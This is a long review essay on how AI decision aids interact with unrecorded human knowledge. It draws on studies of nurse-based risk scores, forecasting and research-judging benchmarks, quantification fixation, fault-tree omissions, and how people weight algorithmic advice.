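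Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, want to collect the exceptions that experienced workers make to written rules. One of their examples is a rule to show an upset customer sympathy before discussing a solution. A worker remembers a customer who got more annoyed each time the worker sympathized, because he wanted to know how much money he would get back. Comparing this case with the ones where sympathy helped reveals a question the rule leaves out, which is whether the customer wants acknowledgement or a remedy. An AI can then ask that question, or pass the case to a person if it can't tell.

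Yuan (2026) goes further in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, proposing systems that would follow experts over long periods to model how they sense trouble before any formal indicator shows it. The paper also proposes a new job, Cognitive Operations Manager. These are ideas for future research, and no experiment supports them yet.

None of these proposals comes with evidence that the captured knowledge improves decisions. CONCERN has such evidence, but it only detects that a nurse is worried and isn't designed to reproduce how she thinks.

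### Forecasting and judging research

AI is now nearly level with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions about future events, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. Four of the professionals beat every bot, but their team led by just 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions.

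Models do much worse at judging research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

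Neither result measures private information. Forecasting questions are about public events, so professionals and bots can draw on much the same published material. The near-tie shows that AI can combine recorded facts about as well as very good human forecasters, but those forecasters didn't have the kind of firsthand knowledge a clinician gets at a patient's bedside. The near-tie does count against the idea that skilled judgment always contains something no model can match, because forecasting takes plenty of judgment and the forecasts were checked against what later happened.

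In TASTE, too, the researchers and the models read the same proposals, so the gap isn't due to facts about the proposals that only the researchers could see. It may come from the researchers' tacit knowledge from years of work. But the "right" answer is only what a researcher preferred, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, a second researcher shared the first one's preference only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and the benchmark uses only those where one proposal scored much higher than the other. The remaining shared preferences could reflect real insight or just the current fashion in the field.

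Part of the gap is also unrelated to tacit knowledge. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues also tried showing the models examples of researchers' past judgments. This helped only some models, and the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. An AI that infers an expert's rules from past decisions can make the same mistake in any field.

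### Only part of the knowledge gets through

Sundaresan concedes that AI memory captures only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces people leave when they work with an AI system. It can't capture physical skills or knowledge that belongs to a whole group. CONCERN has a similar limit. Clicking on its icon shows a doctor which factors produced the score, but not that the patient's face is grey.

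The fourth camp can reply that a trace may be enough to improve a decision. In the triage example, suppose nurses make extra checks on 80% of the patients who look gravely ill and on 10% of the rest. A tool that counts checks can then divide the patients it used to score at 10% into a group with a 29% risk and a group with a 6% risk. That is a real improvement, but a nurse going by her impression can divide the same patients into groups with risks of 55% and 5%. Measured by squared error, counting the checks gives only 31% of the improvement that her impression would.

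The improved score also makes double counting more likely. Suppose the nurse sees a grey face and a score of 29%, and treats the score as independent support for her worry. If she multiplies the odds by eleven, which would have been correct with the old score, she gets 81%. The true risk is still 55%, because the score is high only because of the extra checks. A doctor who hasn't seen the patient can't make this mistake, so the score may be more useful to him than to her.

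A system like this also needs people to keep noticing things. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia's announcement that CONCERN wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital cut its nursing staff because it trusted the score, it would lose the observations the score depends on. Automatic monitors could also weaken the signal, because they record readings whether or not anyone is worried. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments as monitors take over the readings, and plan to adapt the model.

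### People who don't want to be recorded

After the interviews, Song and colleagues asked participants whether their organisation could reuse what they had contributed. Of the 31 participants whose contributions would go to other professionals, 30 said yes, compared with 23 of the 30 whose contributions would go to AI systems. The AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, and five of them mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

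People leave some facts unrecorded on purpose. The human-resources participants in this study had to deal with an employee who complained privately about a manager and asked them not to file or disclose the complaint. Recording the conversation for an AI might improve its advice next time, but it would also break the employee's confidence.

Others may agree to contribute but leave out the awkward parts. Li and Zhao warn that permanent, named records of failures can make people less candid about what went wrong, and their method depends on that candor. Sundaresan hypothesizes that people contribute less to a central system where everyone can search their contributions. The research he cites on monitoring at work is mixed. In one study, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more knowledge sharing.

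These problems may be manageable. About three-quarters of Song and colleagues' participants agreed to share with AI, and the group as a whole said they would be more willing if they got credit and could correct or withdraw their contributions. Sundaresan's design keeps each person's memories on their own system for a similar reason. But an organisation could lose a lot if the people who refuse have the rarest expertise, and a study of 61 people can't show whether they do.

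### Forms and AI-written notes

Recording more can also change what people notice. Vimla Patel and colleagues (2000), in *Impact of a Computer-based Patient Record System on Data Collection, Knowledge Organization, and Reasoning*, studied doctors at a diabetes clinic. On paper, the doctors had written the story of a patient's illness, while the computer divided it into separate items. Videos of consultations showed that the layout of the computer record influenced what doctors and patients talked about. After six months with the system, one doctor went back to paper, and the new notes resembled the computer's format more than the old ones had. The study was small and the software is long out of date, but better AI can't fix this problem afterwards, because if a form leads a doctor not to ask about something, the record has no answer for a model to read.

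Supporters of AI can reply that language models make such forms less necessary. An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note, so the doctor can let the patient talk. However, the scribe's notes also leave things out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and judged that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They rated about one in six of these omissions as major, or roughly two major omissions for every three notes. By comparison, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented. The notes came from a range of experimental set-ups, some much better than others, and newer models may leave out less.

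A perfect summary of the conversation would still leave out whatever nobody said aloud. A patient's grey face won't be in the transcript of a visit unless the doctor remarks on it. A hospital could add cameras, but they would give patients and staff more reason to hold back.

AI-written notes could interfere with a system like CONCERN, which treats a nurse's decision to write something as a sign of concern. If software writes a full note after every bedside visit, a note no longer shows that the nurse thought something was wrong. The loss might be small in intensive care, where Wan and colleagues found the same average number of notes for patients who deteriorated and those who didn't. On an ordinary ward, a hospital might have to track which words the nurse chose to write herself.

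## Do people give less weight to what is not counted, listed or put into words?

Even if a hospital recorded everything its nurses notice, much of it would reach the doctor as a few words next to a number. Experiments on judgment that didn't involve AI suggest that the doctor would give the words less weight than the number. The experiments cover four situations that are easy to confuse: a factor may be written down but not as a number, it may be missing from a list people are using, people may respond to it without being able to explain it, or it may still be unknown because nobody has looked for it.

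### The same facts with and without numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people and registered their plans in advance. In the basic design, participants choose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. Everybody gets the same information, but the researchers randomise which attribute appears as a number and which appears in words, symbols or a bar. If only the information mattered, both groups would choose alike.

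In one experiment, participants chose between two hotels for a holiday. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as 3.0 and 5.0 and the prices as rows of cash symbols, each worth $100. Luxe got 51.6% of the choices when the ratings were shown as numbers, and 33.0% when the prices were. Giving more weight to an attribute when it is shown as a number is called quantification fixation.

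The same thing happened with job candidates, conference venues and charities. Each option in the table has one strong attribute and one weak one.

| Option | Share choosing it when its strong attribute was the number | Share choosing it when its weak attribute was the number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
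| Conference venue that is easier to reach | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Engineer likelier to advance but also to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Charity with the better financial score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Same charity (national US sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Participants must have understood the non-numerical information in at least some of these cases. The interns' grades were given either as letters or as the percentages that usually go with them. For the venues, a key on the screen showed that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3.

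A gap between two groups doesn't show which group's choices are distorted, so Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers they would promote. The first had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying, and the second had 80% and 90%. When both chances were given as numbers, 27.9% chose the first engineer. When both were given in words ("almost certain", "likely"), 32.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance. But 44.2% chose the first engineer when only the chance of advancing was a number, and 21.8% did when only the chance of staying was. So the distortion comes from giving one attribute a number and the other a phrase, not from numbers themselves.

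In Green and Chen's experiment, a score might have changed what people believed about risk as well as how much they cared about it. The promotion study avoided this problem by defining "almost certain" as 95% in its instructions. Participants in every group therefore had the same facts, but the groups still weighed them differently.

Choosing which imaginary engineer to promote has no right answer, so Chang and colleagues also ran a paid task. Each of 1,000 people hired one of two real online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw each worker's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game, with one game's scores shown as numbers and the other's as partly filled bars. The maths scores predicted trivia performance better. When these were shown as numbers, 66.5% of participants hired the worker with the higher maths score, compared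 with 54.5% when the angle scores were shown as numbers. The second group earned 6% less, about 26 cents each instead of 28.

That 6% doesn't measure how much quantification fixation reduced earnings, because both groups saw a mixture of formats and neither shows what people would have earned with two numbers or two bars. People did better when the number was on the more useful attribute. So if a hospital's risk score is a better guide than a written remark about how the patient looks, extra weight on the score might do no harm. The extra weight does harm when the reader underestimates how much the remark adds.

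### Why the number wins

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to use information to judge a difference. It is easy to see that $400 is $300 more than $100. Judging the difference between "likely" and "highly likely" takes more work, even with a key, and people seem to rely on whichever difference they grasp more easily.

To test this, the researchers asked participants to help a city choose between two plans for a park, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw easy scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values in an awkward form, as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was given as a number and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward scores, 72.7% and 78.4% did, so the effect disappeared and, if anything,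 reversed. People who said they were comfortable with numbers also showed more quantification fixation, though actual skill with numbers made no clear difference.

The evidence gives less support to other explanations. People might assume that an attribute was measured because it matters, but participants choosing a restaurant were about as likely to call cost the more important attribute when cost was given as a number (72.4%) as when travel time was (76.4%). People might like numbers for their precision, but the effect persisted when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45. They might also misjudge the size of the non-numerical difference, but *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* reports that 77.6% of participants in one experiment correctly judged the numerical and non-numerical differences to be equal. Neither drawing attention to the size of the differences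 nor making people wait ten seconds before choosing reduced the effect.

In the restaurant study, people's choices changed with the format but their stated view of what mattered did not, much as in Green and Chen's study. So a hospital that asked its doctors whether they valued a nurse's written remarks would probably learn very little about whether the remarks affected their decisions.

Comparison fluency also suggests that making non-numerical information easier to compare could be a remedy. Chang and colleagues propose studying this but haven't tried it. Using the same format for both attributes did work, but somebody has to turn the words into a number or the number into words, and a patient's reasons for refusing intensive care are hard to express as a number.

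### From hotel rooms to hospital wards

In all of these studies, both attributes were written down, so the results can't show what happens to a factor that nobody recorded. They apply far better to a doctor reading "10%" next to a nurse's comment than to the nurse herself.

The nurse may make the opposite mistake. The Carnegie Mellon students who interviewed their subjects gave a dull number too little weight after a vivid conversation. Nothing in Chang's experiments was vivid, since "likely" and a half-filled bar are as dry as any percentage. A plausible guess is that the nurse who saw the patient's grey face gives it too much weight, while the doctor who reads "looks unwell" beside a score gives the same sign too little, but no experiment here compares the two.

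The participants were also mostly online workers doing two-minute surveys, and none were professionals deciding cases in their own field. Training might protect professionals, since a doctor knows from experience what a good nurse means by "not right". But people who are comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, and that group includes many professionals who use risk scores.

Nurses and judges often assess one case at a time, and the evidence for decisions of that kind is weaker than it looks. Chang and colleagues showed another 1,000 people a single hotel and asked whether they would book it. For Luxe, 72.4% said yes when the rating was given as a number and 40.2% when the price was. If people give more weight to numbers, showing the price in dollars should have made them more willing to book Milton, the cheap hotel, but 45.4% said yes, against 49.6% when the rating was the number,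 which is no real difference. The result for Luxe may therefore just reflect people's reluctance to book when they see "$400".

### Causes missing from a chart

The classic evidence on factors missing from the page comes from an experiment about cars that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The experiment used a fault tree, a branching chart of the ways a system can fail. The full chart had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

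Other students got a chart with three branches missing. Failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems". That category's share should have grown by the amount the first group had given the three branches, but it grew by much less.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full chart | "Other" on the shorter chart | What it should have been | Portion of the missing share recovered |
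|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

In the first row, students with the full chart attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Without those branches, students assigned only about six more failures to "other" and the rest to the remaining branches, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shorter chart also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of dangers can therefore make a situation look safer and the listed dangers look more important.

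Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive as laypeople to what the chart left out. In their data, though, the mechanics recovered 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same shorter chart, so experience may have helped more than that description suggests. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference may not be reliable. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but did not eliminate them.

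Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible reasons why people miss what the chart omits. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and put it under a branch that is still there (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the chart to have included everything important (credibility).

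The credibility explanation is plausible because the instructions called the branches on the chart "major deficiencies", so a student could sensibly conclude that anything missing was minor. But the instructions also warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything, and the mechanics already knew that ignition systems fail.

Someone who reads a decision aid's list of the factors behind a score may assume that the designers included whatever was important. That inference is reasonable if the designers chose the factors for their relevance, but not if they chose them because they were already in a hospital's database.

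Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later incorporated results of this kind into support theory (1994). In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description can make an event seem more likely. For example, "sepsis, a bleed or a reaction to the new drug" would seem more likely than "some other complication", even though the latter includes all three.

In the fault tree experiment, the students had to recall the missing causes, while the nurse in the triage example has just seen the patient's grey face and doesn't need a list to remind her of it. The experiment is a better model for relevant things that nobody has in front of them, such as a drug the patient might be taking or a wish she expressed on a previous visit. A professional who has to think of those unaided is in the same position as the mechanics, and will probably think of some of them.

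A related problem arises when a factor is known for some cases and not others. In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (2000), Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found that shoppers gave more weight to attributes with a value for every option than to attributes with missing values. In a hospital ward, every patient may have a risk score, but a nurse has impressions only of the patients she has visited. A doctor deciding which of ten patients gets the one monitored bed may rely on the score because it is the only information available for all ten. Sometimes that is fair. But if the nurse has seen three of the ten and one looked terrible, the doctor should still consider that impression, even though the nurse hasn't seen the other seven.

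### What happens when people have to give reasons

People can't always name the factors that affect their preferences, and asking them for reasons can change those preferences. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for the magazine Consumer Reports. Some of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the tasters' at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who have to give reasons come up with ones that are plausible and easy to say, and then adjust their preferences to match.

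Agreement with a magazine may not be the right standard for judging how much people enjoy jam. A 1993 study by Wilson, Schooler and others instead measured how happy students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Students who gave reasons before choosing were more likely to pick a humorous poster, whose appeal is easier to put into words, over an art print such as a Monet. When asked some weeks later, they were also less happy with their choice.

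Whether giving reasons harms judgment depends on the task. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) found that basketball fans picked fewer winners after analysing their reasons. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at rating advertisements, an intuitive task, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Estimating a patient's risk involves some of both kinds of task, since the nurse reads the patient's face and also adds up what is on the chart.

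The jam experiment was small, but in 2014 more than twenty laboratories repeated a test of Schooler's related finding that describing a face makes it harder to recognise. People who described a robber just before seeing a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to pick him out than people who hadn't. When the description came twenty minutes before the line-up, the gap was only about 4 points. Putting something into words can therefore interfere with knowledge that isn't verbal, but the size of the effect depends a lot on details such as timing.

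Using a risk score doesn't require giving reasons, but institutions often ask staff to justify any departure from the score. A nurse who can't think of a respectable reason may then conclude that she has no reason to depart from it. The Flemish doctors who didn't act on a gut feeling about a sick child may have done much the same. Nursing is very different from tasting jam, though. People who talk about their work every day have better words for it, and explaining a judgment does less harm to the judgment of a nurse who can say "mottled, and breathing with her shoulders" than to that of a student explaining a preference for a jam.

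### Searching where the data are

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the streetlight effect with an online game played by 180 participants, mostly students, from the University of Vienna's subject pool. Groups of five players faced five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% likely), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Every player picked a mountain and earned the value of its gem. The game then revealed what was behind the chosen mountains, and everyone picked again. Players could share a mountain without reducing each other's earnings. In some rounds, the game showed everyone what was behind one mountain before the first pick.

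Showing players a diamond helped, and showing them a topaz made no clear difference. Compared with showing them nothing, showing them a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5%, the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points, and the chance of finding a diamond, in rounds that had one, by 56%.

The arithmetic explains why accurate information could do this. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. An unknown mountain is then worth

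0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

on average. A player who knows where a ruby is can take it twice and earn 12. If she alone explores, she can expect 4 in the first turn. In the second she takes the diamond if she has found one and the ruby otherwise, which is worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7. Her total is 11, so exploring costs her 1. But each of the other four players takes the ruby first and then shares whatever she has found, which gives them 6 + 7 = 13, a gain of 1 each. It is in the group's interest for her to explore and in her own interest not to.

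When no ruby is shown, nobody has a safe choice, so players give up nothing by exploring. If the five players each choose a different mountain, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one diamond and can expect about 13 each, compared with 12 if everyone chooses a known ruby.

Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore attribute the result to free-riding among sensible people, without assuming any bias. Each player preferred that somebody else go and look. The drunk under the lamppost, by contrast, is being silly. The experiment also differs from the fault tree, where people overlooked what was missing, because the players could see the unexplored mountains on the screen the whole time and knew the exact odds.

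The same logic may explain what Hoelzemann and colleagues found in medical genetics. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Follow-up work concentrated on that gene, and a scientist didn't trace the disease to a different gene, ABCA1, until 1999. Across 3,864 diseases, a promising but second-rate early find delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years, compared with diseases where the early finds were poor. Because early finds aren't random, the team also checked the result using genes that humans share with mice, which researchers tend to study first because studying them is cheaper.

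Someone who works alone, pays for her own search and gets all the benefit has no reason to free-ride. On a ward the position is closer to the game. A nurse who goes to look at a patient with a reassuring score spends her own ten minutes, and what she learns is useful to the doctor and to the next shift as well as to the patient. If everyone can see the same score, each may leave the visit to somebody else. The dangerous output is then the middling one that looks good enough to act on, because an alarming score sends people to the bedside and a missing one gives them no excuse to stay away. (Whether people search less after advice from an AI is a question for experiments that include the advice.)

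Unlike the players, nurses have a duty to the patient, which ought to weaken the temptation. Competition weakened it in the game. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, the known ruby reduced exploration by about 20 points instead of 38.6, and when only one could, it had no clear effect. It wouldn't be sensible for a ward to make its nurses compete for patients, but it can assign each visit to a named nurse, so that she can't assume someone else will go.

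## Does AI advice displace what people know or would have found out?

A number from an AI is also an opinion about the answer, and people may treat it as they would an adviser's opinion. If a tool puts a patient's risk at 10%, a nurse who sees that the patient's face is grey may still settle on a risk too close to 10%. Or she may read the 10% and not go to the bed, where she would have seen the patient's face.

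### Averaging with the same weight every time

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* uses the term naive advice weighting for people's habit of averaging an algorithm's estimate with their own at a fixed weight:

final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate.

Suppose the nurse averages her own estimate with the triage tool's estimate of 10%, giving the tool a weight of 70%. When a patient looks gravely ill, she rightly thinks the risk is 55%, but averaging lowers her estimate to 23.5% (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 55). When a patient looks well, she rightly thinks the risk is 5%, but averaging raises her estimate to 8.5%. Using her impressions fully would have reduced the tool's squared error by a quarter, and averaging achieves only about half of that reduction. If the hospital gives a monitored bed to anyone above 20%, the patient who looks ill still gets one.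 If the cut-off is 25%, he doesn't, although the nurse knew his risk was more than twice that.

The same weight can also be too low. Suppose the nurse hasn't seen the next patient and guesses 30% from his chart alone. The tool uses the same chart and gives 10%. She has no information to add, so she should accept the 10%, but averaging with the same weight leaves her at 16%.

To test for this habit, the researchers asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They compared sets in which private information was valuable for only some products with sets in which it was valuable for all or none. Someone who sees only one kind of product can settle on how much weight to give the algorithm's prediction, but someone who sees both kinds has to keep changing that weight. Participants tended not to, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Averaging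 your own prediction with the algorithm's is a reasonable hedge if you can't tell whether you have useful information that the algorithm lacks. People did better in a second experiment that showed them which features the algorithm used.

A fixed weight does the most harm when people rarely have something to add. If a nurse can add something for only one patient in fifty, and she uses the same weight for every patient, she may do best on average by giving the tool a weight of, say, 95%. Her estimate for the patient who looks gravely ill is then 12%. The same weight would still put the chance that Meehl's professor goes to the cinema at 86%, even though he has a broken leg.

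### Blame for departing from advice

A person can also hold the right belief and not act on it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model someone who minds a mistake more if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation. The recommendation becomes her reference point, so she compares the actual outcome with the one she would have had by following it.

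Suppose the hospital considers leaving a deteriorating patient without a monitored bed four times as bad as giving one to a patient who doesn't need it. The nurse should then give a patient a monitored bed whenever the risk of deterioration is above 20%. Now suppose a mistake feels twice as bad to her when she has gone against the tool's advice.

| Tool's advice | Calculation | Risk above which she gives a bed |
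|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) | 20% |
| Give a bed | 1 ÷ (1 + 8) | 11% |
| Don't give a bed | 2 ÷ (2 + 4) | 33% |

If the tool advises against a bed, a patient whose risk she correctly puts at 25% goes without one, and if it advises a bed, a patient at 15% gets one he shouldn't have. Her estimates already account for anything she learned from the tool, so a researcher who asked only for them would find nothing wrong.

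The patient who looks gravely ill gets a bed whatever the tool advises, because 55% is well above 33%. McLaughlin and Spiess show more generally that the distortion disappears when the person is sure of the answer and can be large when many mistakes are unavoidable. In some situations, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

They give two reasons to expect this behaviour. Psychologists have found that people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and a mistake made against advice feels like a loss. Institutions also examine such mistakes more closely. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she kept to accepted practice, and a manager who hired a poor worker can defend the decision more easily if the applicant's test score was good.

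People are often blamed more for too little caution than for too much. A doctor who orders a needless test may annoy an insurer, but she is unlikely to be sued. Fear of blame then mostly encourages caution, and people are most likely to disregard private information that is reassuring, such as the Riga doctors' often correct sense that a feverish child was fine. The nurse's worry about a grey face is less likely to be disregarded, provided that nobody blames her for wasting a bed.

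The model contains no data of its own. Its best support is the shift that Albright found in Kentucky when only the bail recommendations changed. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite experiments in which people stayed closer to advice if they saw it before forming their own view. But blame doesn't explain that result very well, since a person can be blamed for departing from the advice whether they saw it before or after forming a view. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that a pull towards the recommendation could improve decisions if staff were taking too many risks to begin with. They suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's assessment is uncertain, so that people are free to use what they know.

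### Radiologists who relied too much on themselves

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of displacement in an experiment with 227 radiologists. They read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford, some alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history counts as an unrecorded factor.

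Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged each reading against the average opinion of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The radiologists took about 4% longer when they had the AI, so they weren't using it to save time.

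In the average, gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Those who had been unsure without the AI also did better with it, while those who had been confident that the condition was absent, and were usually right, did worse. Someone who made the best possible use of both sources would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

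To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI.

Someone who weighs both correctly has b and d equal to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she didn't already have. The radiologists' d was 0.88, close to the ideal, but their b was only 0.26. If the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten, the radiologists multiplied them by 1.8.

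The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and the AI puts one patient's risk at 30% because of a faint shadow. The radiologist has already seen the shadow, thinks it is harmless and puts the risk at 5%. If the AI's figure is based only on the shadow, she has no reason to change her mind. But because 30% is three times the usual rate, she treats it as new evidence of disease. Even if she gives it only a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves, she raises her estimate to about 7%. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the best use of the evidence would have lowered them.

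This is strong evidence that experts do not generally defer to AI. Most of these radiologists would have come closer to the specialists' assessments by copying the AI. Paying them for accuracy made no clear difference.

The experiment is also close to a direct test of crowding out. If the AI's predictions had crowded out the clinical history, the history would have helped radiologists less when they could also see the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference. But the history's whole effect was only 4%, so the experiment could have missed a substantial reduction. The radiologists also knew that the AI hadn't been given the history, whereas hotline workers and nurses often don't know what information their tools lack.

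### Advice that ends the search for more

A person who uses everything she knows may still know less than she would have without the advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that this can make decisions worse even if the advice is true and the person reasons perfectly.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whom to treat. Treatment helps severely ill patients a lot (3 points each) and low-risk patients a little (1 point), but it harms a third group (−3 points). The doctor can't tell the groups apart without testing, and more thorough testing takes more effort. An AI then identifies every severe case without error. The table shows the example for 100 patients, with the average number the doctor treats.

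| Group | Patients | Benefit of treating one | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10 | +3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Low-risk | 30 | +1 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 60 | −3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total benefit | | | 36.4 | 30.0 |

With the AI, the doctor treats all ten severe cases and stops testing everyone else. She no longer misses a severe case or treats anyone who will be harmed, but she also misses all the low-risk patients she used to find. The total benefit falls by 17.6%.

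She stops testing because the AI has already identified the severe cases, and finding low-risk patients isn't worth the effort by itself. Finding the severe cases used to justify the tests, which also identified some low-risk patients. But she knows no more about the remaining 90 patients than she did before, and treatment would still harm two of them for each one it helped.

The doctor is better off, because her testing took effort worth 24.4 points, and the benefit after subtracting effort rises from 12.0 to 30.0. If those points represent the hospital's money, she is right to stop testing. The fall in decision quality is a net loss only if the patients' health deserves more weight relative to her effort than she gives it. That could easily be true, because she saves the effort while her patients bear the consequences.

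Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen if only two states of the world matter, such as infected and not infected. Suppose a doctor would test until she puts the chance of infection below 10% or above 70%, and then act. If advice moves her estimate from 40% to 50%, she still tests. If it moves her estimate to 5%, she doesn't test, but she is already at least as sure as testing would have made her. The proof holds for any actions and payoffs, provided the cost of testing depends on how much uncertainty it removes. With three states, advice can settle one question and remove the reason to investigate another.

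The researchers chose their numbers to show that harm is possible, so the 17.6% isn't a forecast. In another example, a classifier sorts patients into three serious categories and a routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from the serious categories, but decision quality falls by only 0.6%. The researchers also show that where harmful advice exists, making advice gradually more informative can lower decision quality before raising it. Perfect advice does no harm because it leaves nothing to find out.

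If the nurse cared only whether her patient would deteriorate, she would be in the safe, two-state case. But a visit to the bed also tells her whether the patient is in pain, and gives the patient a chance to say that she never wants to go into intensive care again. A trustworthy estimate of 10% covers only deterioration, yet it may remove the nurse's main reason for a visit during which she would have learned the rest. Unlike the players in the mountain game, she wouldn't be leaving the search to somebody else.

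### Reduced effort in experiments

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured effort in a 2024 online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with or without an assessment from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. They put in less effort when they saw that the AI was confident, but this reduced the quality of their own information only slightly. When people had to make every decision themselves, those who saw the AI's full assessment were significantly more accurate than those who saw none of it.

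The fact-checkers, like the radiologists, didn't follow the AI enough. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from mistakes in combining its assessment with their own. Their main fault was overconfidence in their own evidence, whereas the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

Fact-checking is a two-state problem, since a statement is either true or false, so the result is what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem assumes a perfect reasoner and the fact-checkers weren't perfect. The participants were also laypeople checking public claims, with no patient to visit, and the experiment didn't test whether they missed something useful that they would have noticed while checking.

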